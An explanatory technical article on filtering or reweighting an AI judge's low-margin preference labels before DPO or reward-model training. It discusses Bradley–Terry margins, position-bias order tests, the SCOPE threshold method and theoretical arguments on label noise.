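# Filtering an AI judge's uncertain preference labels before training a stronger model

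## What does it mean to filter an AI judge's preference labels?

Filtering an AI judge's preference labels means discarding comparisons that the judge, the AI model that labelled them, was close to undecided about, so that a language model doesn't train on them. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model being trained, called the policy, learns from many thousands of these pairs and becomes more likely to write responses like the chosen ones. The technique was first developed with human labels, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that most of the popular datasets for training directly on preference pairs now take their labels from an AI model.

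Some judges are language models that read both responses and pick the better one. Others are reward models, which give each response a numerical score. A reward model that scores two responses 5 and −5 produces the same label as one that scores them 1.2 and 1.1, so the label doesn't show how close the scores were. Filtering tries to use information that the label leaves out, such as a small gap between scores or a verdict that flips when the two responses swap places.

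### From two responses to a label

Suppose someone asks a language model whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The model samples two responses, which no human has compared. The first warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The second says that ibuprofen is fine with nearly everything.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used a very small judge to label such pairs. They took a language model with 125 million parameters (OPT-125M) or half a billion (Qwen2.5-0.5B), replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on pairs that humans had labelled. The judge then labelled the remaining pairs, and they trained policies of 1.3 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. A weak judge is one that is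 smaller or less capable than the policy it labels for.

Say the judge scores the careful answer 1.4 and the breezy one 0.4. The careful answer becomes the chosen response, and the score margin, chosen minus rejected, is 1.0. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, turns that margin into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

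Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the judge's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the margin between the two scores, so adding ten points to both does not change it. A margin of 0.1 gives a probability of about 52%, a margin of 1 about 73%, and a margin of 3 about 95%.

Afzali and colleagues used the same formula to train the judge, adjusting its parameters to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the human-labelled pairs, where $y_c$ is the response the human chose and $y_r$ the one the human rejected. The resulting judges were only modestly accurate. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons of chatbot replies, OPT-125M agreed with the human label on 63.8% of the pairs it had not trained on, and Qwen2.5-0.5B on 63.2%. Measured against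 the human labels, which are themselves unreliable, more than a third of the judges' labels were wrong.

The accuracy of the 73% for the ibuprofen pair therefore depends on the judge. The figure is correct if humans agree with the judge on about 73% of all pairs with a margin near 1, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

### From a label to a training step

The older of the two ways to use the label is to train a new reward model on the labelled pairs, then use it for reinforcement learning. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) study the first of these steps, training the reward model, with weak judges. In one case, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model labels pairs for an 8-billion-parameter one. They train the larger model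 on the judge's probability rather than its verdict alone, so if the judge gives a response a 52% chance of being the better one, the larger model's target is also 52%. Their results suggest that gains on one dataset may not fully carry over to another. After plain training on one harmlessness dataset, the larger Qwen model beat its judge by 1.48 percentage points on held-out pairs from that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on a different harmlessness dataset.

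The other way skips the second reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the Bradley–Terry model. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

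In $h$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to a response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO. The difference between their logarithms is positive if the response has become more likely during training and negative if it has become less likely. A larger value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Subtracting $h$ for the rejected response from $h$ for the chosen one gives the implicit margin, which comes from the policy's own probabilities and not from any judge. The sigmoid turns this margin into a probability, as in Bradley–Terry. The negative logarithm makes the loss large where that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset.

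For the ibuprofen pair, the policy starts identical to the reference model, so the implicit margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A training step slightly raises the careful answer's probability relative to the breezy one's. If after many steps the careful answer's log-probability has risen by 4 and the breezy one's has fallen by 6, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit margin is 1 and the loss has dropped to about 0.31.

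Rafailov and colleagues also show that DPO weights each pair's effect on the policy by $\sigma(-\text{implicit margin})$, which is one half for every pair at the start and shrinks as the policy moves toward the labeled preference. This weight doesn't depend on the judge's score margin, so a pair the judge labeled with 52% confidence enters training with the same weight as one it labeled with 95% confidence. Lambert lists this equal treatment among the weaknesses of DPO that later variants try to repair. In the experiments by Afzali and colleagues, a bad label harmed the policy twice, because they fine-tuned the policy to imitate the judge's chosen responses before running DPO.

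### Filtering and reweighting

Margin filtering removes every pair whose score margin falls below a threshold. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which applies preference training to models that take images as input, keeps a pair only if the chosen response outscores the rejected one by at least δ, a number the experimenters set by trial. Another version ranks all pairs by margin and keeps a fixed share, such as the top 30%.

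Reweighting keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by a number that depends on the judge's confidence. Afzali and colleagues use the weight $2(\sigma(m) - 0.5)$, where $m$ is the margin between the two scores. This weight is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the margin grows. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is either 0 or 1.

Four invented pairs show the difference. The threshold is 0.5.

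| Pair | Judge's scores | Score margin | Bradley–Terry probability | Margin filtering | Weight under reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia: Canberra against Sydney | 2.2 and −0.8 | 3.0 | 95% | kept | 0.91 |
| Ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets | 1.4 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 73% | kept | 0.46 |
| Two birthday greetings for a colleague | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | removed | 0.20 |
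| Two proofs, one with a false step | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 52% | removed | 0.05 |

The filter keeps both the Canberra and ibuprofen pairs and weights them equally. Reweighting gives the Canberra pair about twice the influence of the ibuprofen pair and eighteen times that of the proofs. It therefore reduces the influence of pairs that a filter would drop and also changes the balance among those it would keep.

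Filtering reduces the amount of data. A threshold of 2 would leave only one pair in the table. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) selected pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores on a grading rubric. A minimum gap of one left 148,764 pairs, and a minimum of five left 1,815. Anyone who compares two thresholds is also comparing two dataset sizes, unless they equalise them.

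A threshold of 1 can mean different things in different papers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the difference between two ratings on a dataset's own scale. One point on that scale is not one unit in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a one-point margin does not imply a 73% probability that the higher-rated response is preferred.

### When the judge is weaker than its student

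In the AI-labelled datasets that Lambert describes, a frontier model rates the responses, and the policy being trained is often less capable than this judge. If the judge cannot tell which of two responses is better, the policy probably could not have learned much from the pair. This reasoning fails when the judge is weaker than the policy, because the policy may already represent distinctions that the judge does not.

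Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe two possible outcomes of training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. The strong model may learn to imitate the supervisor, including its mistakes, because it is trained to match those labels. Or the labels may draw out knowledge the strong model already has. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only needs to elicit that ability. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise describes this second outcome as eliciting latent knowledge rather than instilling new capabilities.

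Their experiments at OpenAI found some of both. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On reward modelling, the task closest to preference labelling, it recovered much less. (For policies that write text, Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, report that a weak judge's labels can match human ones.)

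Burns and colleagues stress that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the example rather than being random. If a judge mislabelled one pair in three by chance, the errors would average out in a large enough dataset. But if it mislabels proofs because it cannot follow algebra, adding more proofs will not help. Filtering can remove such pairs when the judge's confusion shows up as a small margin. The policy then trains on the pairs that were easy for the judge and has to extend what it learned to the hard ones, a problem that Burns and colleagues call easy-to-hard generalization. In the table's examples, it learns from the Canberra and ibuprofen pairs and must work out by itself that a false step invalidates a proof.

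### What a small margin can mean

The label may be unreliable. One response is better and the judge is able to tell which, but the error in its scores is larger than the difference between them. If the judge had trained on a different sample of human labels, it might have scored the ibuprofen answers 0.1 apart, or in the opposite order. Averaging several judges would help in this case, and a filter removes labels that are mostly noise.

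The pair may instead be a real near-tie. If two friendly birthday greetings are about equally good, people would split over them, and the judge's probability should be near one half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that preference labels in real datasets reflect ambiguity and disagreement about values as well as quality. Even a better judge would be uncertain about a near-tie like this. Training the policy as though one greeting had won teaches it a preference that people in general do not share.

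The judge may also be unable to tell which response is better. A mathematician would easily pick a sound proof over a faulty one, but a 125-million-parameter model can't tell them apart. Averaging more judges of that size doesn't help. A strong policy might also learn the most from this pair if it were labelled correctly. The margin may not be small even when the judge can't tell which proof is sound. If the faulty proof is longer and the judge favours length, the wrong label can pass the filter with a margin of 2.

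The score margin alone cannot distinguish these cases, and measuring directly how common each one is would require a stronger reference than the judge. Tao and Li provide partial evidence. Their judge, OPT-125M, matched the human label on 60.6% of HH-RLHF pairs. Where the two disagreed, an independent reward model scored the judge's choices only 0.36 points lower on average than the responses it rejected. Where they agreed, the judge's choices scored 2.27 points higher on average. Tao and Li conclude that the judge errs mainly when the responses differ subtly. The small average gap only weakly supports this, because large gaps in opposite directions would cancel out, and the reward model scored the judge's choice higher in 44.3% of the disagreements.

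In their second, more informative test, they asked GPT-4 to judge 100 pairs on which the judge and human had agreed and 100 on which they had disagreed, ten times each, and measured how often it gave its majority answer. The share was 0.84 for the agreed pairs and 0.66 for the disputed ones, where the minimum possible is 0.5. Many of the disputed pairs therefore seem hard to separate even for a far more capable model, as near-ties would be. However, neither test sorted pairs by the judge's own margin, and crowd workers' opinions of chatbot replies are unlikely to reflect distinctions that only an expert could draw.

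The answer matters more when more pairs have small margins, and many pairs in common datasets do. Pang and colleagues find that ratings differ by less than one point in roughly half the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs with AI ratings. They argue that these pairs still carry useful signal if the training method suits them, and dispute what they describe as the usual practice of treating such pairs as noise and dropping them.

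## How can one tell that a judge is unsure about a pair?

The signs of a judge's uncertainty depend on what the judge outputs. Reward models give each response a score and rubric graders give each a rating, so a small gap between the two numbers suggests that the judge is unsure. A language model that reads both responses side by side outputs only a verdict, so one has to estimate its uncertainty from the probability it assigns to that verdict, or ask again with the responses in the other order and see whether the verdict changes.

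### Gaps between scores and ratings

A reward model has to score both responses to label a pair, so computing the margin between the scores requires no extra model runs. To learn how reliable a particular judge is at a given margin, experimenters can group pairs with trusted labels by margin and measure the judge's accuracy in each group.

A language model can also rate each response separately against a rubric, for example from 1 to 9, but two responses often get the same whole-number rating. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had several models rate responses from RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. The two responses' most likely ratings tied on 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge, and on 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

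These ties hide information, because the model assigns a probability to every rating before it outputs one. Suppose it gives the first response a 7 with probability 0.6, an 8 with 0.3 and a 6 with 0.1, and gives the second response a 7 with 0.6, a 6 with 0.3 and an 8 with 0.1. Both responses get a 7, but their probability-weighted averages are 7.2 and 6.8, which favours the first. On the pairs that had tied, the averages identified the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter that drops every pair with equal ratings therefore discards many fairly good labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, use the same kind of average, on a scale of 1 to 10, when they train a policy directly on a language model's ratings.

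### The probability behind a verdict

To compare two responses, experimenters usually label them A and B and ask the judge for one letter. The model computes a number, called a logit, for every word or symbol it could output next. Rescaling only the logits for "A" and "B" gives two probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "A" is the sigmoid of its logit minus the logit for "B", the same formula that turns a score margin into a probability. A verdict with a probability of 73% therefore corresponds to a margin of 1, and any threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the margin.

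The probability a judge assigns to its verdict is often far too high. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks: RewardBench, MT-Bench (answers to multi-turn questions) and Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two chatbots). On MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B assigned more than 90% probability to its verdict for 91% of the pairs. A quarter of those verdicts contradicted the human label.

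Letting the judge reason in writing before it answers can make its verdict probability less informative, because the judge commits to one line of argument and then gives the matching verdict with near certainty. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the standard deviation of the verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.065 to 0.002 for GPT-4o and from 0.318 to 0.215 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%, so reasoning may improve a small judge's labels but leave less information for filtering them.

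### Asking in both orders

Language models that compare two responses in one prompt tend to favour one of the two positions, a tendency known as position bias. The order test looks for it by asking twice. For the ibuprofen pair, with a careful answer and a breezy one, the two verdicts can combine in four ways:

| Verdict with the careful answer first | Verdict with the breezy answer first | Result |
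|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | Consistent: the careful answer wins |
| Breezy | Breezy | Consistent: the breezy answer wins |
| Careful | Breezy | Inconsistent: the first position wins both times |
| Breezy | Careful | Inconsistent: the second position wins both times |

Reward models always pass this test because they never see the two responses together. The test therefore can't show whether a small scoring judge, such as the 125-million-parameter one that Afzali and colleagues used, is unsure about a pair.

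The simplest way to handle an inconsistent pair, where the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places, is to drop it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, instead call it a tie and declare a winner only when the same answer wins in both orders. The two methods are equivalent for standard DPO, which needs a chosen response that a tie doesn't provide. They differ in win counts and in training methods that accept a 50% preference as a target.

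Lee and colleagues average the two probabilities. Suppose the judge gives the careful answer 95% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The verdict flips, but the average is 67.5%, so the judge leans towards the careful answer overall. Wang and colleagues compared combining the verdicts from the two orders with combining the probabilities, using a prompt that allowed ties and scoring a tie as half correct. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 56.7% when they combined verdicts and 73.1% when they combined probabilities. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%. The two methods give the same answer whenever the orders agree, so the gain came from the inconsistent pairs. Even on those pairs, a small judge's probabilities can provide substantial information about which response is better.

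Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two presentation orders can lead to the opposite decisions from dropping pairs where its preference flips. Suppose the judge assigns a 95% probability that the first response is better in one order and 40% in the other, which averages 67.5%. For another pair, it assigns 55% in both orders. A 60% cutoff on the average keeps the pair that flipped and removes the consistent one, while dropping flipped pairs does the reverse.

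Averaging doesn't remove position bias exactly, either. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model a judge's verdict as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_i - s_j + a\,b$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their scores. The number $b$ is the judge's pull towards the first position (negative if it favours the second), and $a$ is 1 when item $i$ comes first and −1 when it comes second. Take a score gap of 1 and a pull of 2. The judge prefers item $i$ with a probability of 95% in one order and 27% in the other, which averages to 61%. Without the pull, the probability would be 73%. The average is too close to one half because the sigmoid flattens out near 100%, so the favourable order adds less than the unfavourable order takes away. A filter on the averaged probability would then remove more of this judge's labels than its underlying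 preferences justify. If the model holds, averaging the log-odds (3 and −1 here) recovers the correct gap of 1.

### How often verdicts flip

In an early measurement, Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. The largest, PaLM 2 L, preferred the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the smaller PaLM 2 S on 21%, and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, on 56%. PaLM 2 XS was still a usable judge after its preferences were averaged over the two orders. When it labelled the data for a policy of its own size, human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. They did so 71% of the time when the labels came from PaLM 2 L, a far stronger judge than the policy. Neither judge was weaker than the policy, and there was no run without averaging for comparison, so the results don't show how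 much averaging helped.

Zheng and colleagues made the test deliberately hard. They sampled two answers from GPT-3.5 to each opening question in MT-Bench, so the answers were very similar, and asked three judges to compare them in both orders:

| Judge | Same result in both orders | First position favoured | Second position favoured | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
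| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the name "Assistant A" rather than the position. Just renaming the assistants in the prompt more than doubled its consistency, to 56.2%, so a flip rate depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

Some judges that are neither very small nor very old still change their verdicts when the two answers swap places. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 language models, with every comparison shown in both orders. The estimated position bias varied widely in size, and some judges favoured the first position while others favoured the second. The five judges that changed their verdicts most often on Chatbot Arena included a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, as one might expect, but also Mistral-Small 3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

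### Do flips and small margins pick out the same pairs?

The DIAL equation suggests that the order test partly measures how close the two responses' scores are. Swapping the responses changes the judge's more likely verdict only if its position bias is larger than the gap between the scores. With a bias of 0.3, the judge flips only on pairs less than 0.3 apart. With a bias of 2, it also flips on pairs with a clear winner. If the bias is the same for every pair, the order test is a margin filter whose threshold is set by the judge's bias rather than chosen by anyone, and it discards more data when the judge is more biased. The equivalence is only approximate, because the bias may vary between pairs and Cai and colleagues fit their scores to the chatbots that wrote the responses rather than to single responses.

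There is less direct evidence. Zheng and colleagues got their low consistency rates on near-identical answers, and report that position bias was less prominent in some other comparisons. Cai and colleagues also cite work by Shi and colleagues in which order sensitivity varied with how difficult the comparison was.

For example, Xue, Liu and Hu (2026) labelled pairs of products to train models that rank products for an online shop, in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*. Each pair consists of two products for a search query, and is labelled in the same way as a pair of written responses. Three large language models (Qwen3.5-122B, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) judged every pair in both orders. A judge's vote counted only if it picked the same product both times. If its choice changed with the order, or it declared a tie, it counted as abstaining. A pair stayed in the dataset if at least one judge voted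 and all the votes agreed.

The filter kept 10,511 of 23,000 pairs and discarded 12,489 (54.3%). No judge had cast a valid vote on 12,350 of the discarded pairs. The other 139 had contradictory votes. They made up about 2% of the pairs on which at least two judges had voted, so judges that were each consistent with themselves rarely disagreed with one another. The share of pairs a judge voted on ranged from 8.5% for Qwen to 43.0% for Gemma, and as a result Gemma cast the only vote on most of the 4,223 kept pairs that had a single vote.

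The 54.3% includes both flips and declared ties, so it is not a flip rate. It is also high by design, because the pairs came from neighbouring positions in the shop's existing ranking, where products tend to be about equally suitable. Xue and colleagues released the surviving pairs as a benchmark. For training they used a separate, private set of about 4,400 pairs, on which Qwen and Gemma had to agree in both orders. The models they trained have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the judges.

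To find harder pairs after the first round of training, they selected those that the trained model scored nearly equally and sent them to Qwen and Gemma. Over further rounds, the share of these pairs that got an agreed label fell from 26% to 6%. The remaining small-margin pairs were mostly two good products or two bad ones, on which the judges tied. Small margins in the trained model thus went with a lack of consistent verdicts from the two judges, as one would expect if both signals respond to near-ties. The count of pairs without an agreed label again includes both ties and flips, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order.

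### Choosing a threshold with SCOPE

Badshah and colleagues combine the order test and the verdict probability in one number, which they call bidirectional preference entropy. They average the judge's two probabilities for the same response into $\bar p$ and compute

$$s = -\big[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big]$$

The entropy is highest, about 0.69, when $\bar p$ is 50%, and falls to 0.20 when $\bar p$ is 95%. The ibuprofen pair, with an average of 67.5%, has an entropy of 0.63. Sorting pairs by entropy gives the same order as sorting them by how far $\bar p$ is from 50%, so any advantage comes from the averaging, not from the entropy formula.

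They compared this measure with three others, using Llama-3.1-70B and three Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. Calibration error measures how closely stated probabilities match actual accuracy. If a judge is well calibrated, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. A filter depends more on discrimination, which is whether wrong labels get lower confidence than right ones. A judge that reports 80% for every pair and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but useless for filtering. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random correct label has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range over the four judges and three benchmarks.

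| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the judge states in words | 0.06–0.21 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Probability of the verdict, one order | 0.09–0.24 | 0.66–0.80 |
| Whether the verdicts in the two orders match | 0.08–0.20 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Entropy of the averaged probability | 0.06–0.17 | 0.69–0.82 |

Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the entropy measure in seven of the twelve combinations, but it could not separate right labels from wrong ones. Matching verdicts requires two queries, yet it never gave a higher AUROC than the probability from a single order. The entropy measure had the highest AUROC in all twelve combinations, but it led the single-order probability by between 0.001 and 0.073. On a further set of safety comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B as judge, the single-order probability was slightly better. The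 second query therefore improves the ranking of pairs modestly, and the entropy measure requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

SCOPE then sets the threshold. The user picks a tolerable error rate α, such as 10%, and supplies some pairs with human labels, the calibration set. SCOPE chooses the loosest entropy threshold at which the labels it accepts from this set satisfy

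$$\text{wrong labels accepted} - \alpha \times \text{labels accepted} \le -1$$

With α at 10%, at most nine of 100 accepted labels may be wrong. The −1 allows for the next, unseen label being wrong. Badshah and colleagues state that the error rate among accepted labels on new pairs is then at most α.

With a target error rate of 10% on MT-Bench, SCOPE kept 24.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's labels and 54.3% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Measured against human labels, 9.7% of the Qwen labels it kept were wrong, compared with 26.9% without a filter. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, it kept only 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's labels. A small judge can therefore meet a strict error target only if most of its labels are discarded. The experiments didn't include training a policy, and they left out pairs that humans had called a tie, which are the clearest cases of real ambiguity.

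The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable, meaning that they behave like random draws from one pool. When Badshah and colleagues set the threshold on RewardBench and applied it to the harder MT-Bench, the error rate was between 15.7% and 19.3%, depending on the judge, instead of 10%. Someone who calibrates on a public benchmark and then filters pairs written by their own policy runs the same risk. Flipping 10% of the human calibration labels at random to simulate noise kept the error rate low but cut the share of Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench labels that SCOPE accepted from 24.8% to 1.5%. The amount of human labelling is less of an obstacle, since about 200 calibration pairs gave most of the benefit.

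The guarantee is also too strong. Badshah and colleagues say it holds however weak the judge is, but it fails for a judge that is wrong on 25% of pairs at every level of confidence. Whatever threshold SCOPE picks, a quarter of the labels it accepts on new pairs will be wrong. With many calibration sets, SCOPE will correctly accept nothing. But in more than 5% of calibration sets, the ten most confident labels will all be right by luck, which is enough to satisfy the condition for a 10% target. The proof treats calibration pairs and new pairs as interchangeable even after the threshold is set, although only the calibration pairs were used to set it. The measured error rates are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

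### Judges that are consistently wrong

The order test detects only errors that depend on position. A judge that favours longer responses picks the longer one in either order, and one that can't follow algebra may choose the same faulty proof twice. Both judges pass the test, and may also assign their choices a high probability. Making a judge more consistent doesn't solve this problem. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three example judgments to the prompt, but warn that the more consistent judge may not be more accurate.

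Agreement between several judges also fails to reveal a tendency they all share. In the shopping benchmark, the label favoured the cheaper product in 58.7% of the pairs where the prices differed. Xue and colleagues think this reflects what shoppers want, but it could also be a tendency the three judges share, and swapping the products would not show which. As a check, they had a fourth model, Claude Opus 5, judge 45 of the pairs, and it agreed with 43 of the labels. No human has verified the labels.

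A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 gradings. It therefore made the mistake in both orders on at least four questions. In one example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced the failures to six, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to three.

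## Why might removing small-margin pairs help, and when should it not?

A judge makes more mistakes on pairs it scores almost equally, so removing those pairs leaves a dataset with a smaller share of wrong labels. But a model could have learned the most from the removed pairs if their labels had been right. Both effects are easiest to see in a simplified judge whose errors are purely random.

### A judge with random errors

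Let $T$ be the true difference in quality between two responses, positive if the first is better. The judge's score difference is $M = T + E$, where $E$ is its error, and the judge labels the first response as chosen if $M$ is positive. Suppose that $T$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score margin is the size of $M$, and the label is wrong when $M$ and $T$ have opposite signs.

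If the judge observes a margin of $m$, the true gap in the direction of the label has a mean of $m/2$ and a variance of 1/2. On average, half of the margin is error. The chance that the true gap points the other way is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid m) = Q\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Since $M$ has a variance of 2, the share of pairs with a margin above $m$ is $2Q(m/\sqrt2)$. The chance that a label is wrong is therefore exactly half the share of pairs with larger margins. It is close to 0 for the pair with the largest margin, 25% for the middle pair and 50% for the last, and it rises in a straight line down the ranking.

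A filter that keeps only pairs with margins above a threshold $t$ keeps a share $2q$ of them, where $q = Q(t/\sqrt2)$. The error probabilities of the kept pairs are spread evenly between 0 and $q$, so their error rate is $q/2$. Without a threshold, $q$ is 0.5 and 25% of the labels are wrong. A threshold of 1 lowers $q$ to 0.24, so the filter keeps 48% of the pairs and cuts the error rate to 12%.

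The filter discards many good labels. Of the labels it removes, 63% are right and 37% are wrong.

Filtering also cleans a worse judge's labels less well. If the judge's errors have twice the spread, 35% of its labels are wrong, close to the 36% disagreement with human labels that Afzali and colleagues measured for OPT-125M. Keeping the same share of pairs, 48%, lowers that error rate only to 26%. All of these calculations assume that the judge's errors are random, not systematic like a preference for longer responses.

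### Shrinkage and inflation

A lower error rate helps only if wrong labels do harm. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that wrong labels shrink the parameters of a model trained on them. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and that the labeller prefers the better response with probability $\sigma(\Delta + \zeta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true reward gap and $\zeta$ is an error unrelated to $\Delta$.

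Suppose the gap between two responses is 2, and an error is equally likely to add or subtract 1.5. Without the error, the labeller would prefer the better response 88% of the time. With it, the probability is 97% in half the cases and 62% in the other half, an average of 80%. A learner that doesn't account for the error infers a gap of about 1.4 instead of 2, so the weights it learns are too small.

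The proof assumes that the error is small compared with the gap, which is least plausible for the near-ties that a filter removes. But the conclusion holds without this assumption if positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely, because the average of $\sigma(\Delta+z)$ and $\sigma(\Delta-z)$ is closer to one half than $\sigma(\Delta)$ for an error $z$ of any size.

It is less clear how much the shrinkage matters. If every gap shrinks by the same factor, a reward model still ranks all responses correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a correct ranking is enough for picking the best response. In DPO, uniform shrinkage has the same effect on the ideal policy as a larger $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ would undo it. Uneven shrinkage is harder to repair. For example, if the judge is noisier about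 proofs than about facts, training on its labels would make the policy give too little weight to sound reasoning.

According to Deng and colleagues, selecting pairs with large margins inflates the parameters, which offsets the shrinkage. A label with a large margin is unlikely to be reversed. When the observed margin is large, the error is also probably in the same direction as the label, so the selected labels look more one-sided than the true preferences.

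They don't show that inflation and shrinkage cancel out, and in the random-error model a strict filter overshoots. Suppose people prefer the better response 88% of the time when the true gap is 1. These are the judge's labels for such pairs:

| Threshold | Share of all pairs kept | Kept labels that favour the better response, at a true gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 88% |
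| 1 | 48% | 96% |
| 2 | 16% | 99% |

A very light filter corrects the shrinkage here. The filter with the attractive 12% error rate makes the labels too one-sided, so a learner will overestimate the gaps. The best threshold also depends on the human preference rate, which someone choosing a threshold by error rate alone would miss.

Deng and colleagues warn of an extreme case in which some set of weights fits every remaining label. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so training needs regularisation or early stopping. Training on their selected pairs usually produced better policies than training on the full datasets, but this doesn't show that inflation was the reason. The policies had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied one of the margins.

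### The mean-squared-error argument

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different problem, which is that most datasets hold one label per pair and the training loss treats that label as certain. If only 60% of people would prefer the response labeled as better, the ideal loss would weight the two possible labels 60 to 40.

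For one pair, the squared difference between the ideal loss and the actual one is $(1-p)^2d^2$. Here $p$ is the probability that people prefer the chosen response, and $d$ is the difference between the scores that the reward model in training gives the two responses. Averaging over the dataset, Lin and colleagues arrive at

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\times \mathbb{E}[d^2].$$

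The bracketed term is small when $p$ is high on average and varies little, so the method keeps the pairs to which an initial reward model gives the largest margins.

The formula splits one average into a product of two, which is valid only if $(1-p)^2$ and $d^2$ are uncorrelated. But $p = \sigma(d)$, so the two are closely related. Without the split, the error is 0 for an exact tie, because a reward model that scores two responses equally has the same loss whichever one the label favours. The error peaks at about 0.08 near a score difference of 1.3 and falls to 0.005 at 4. By this measure, the most harmful pairs are those with moderate score differences rather than ties.

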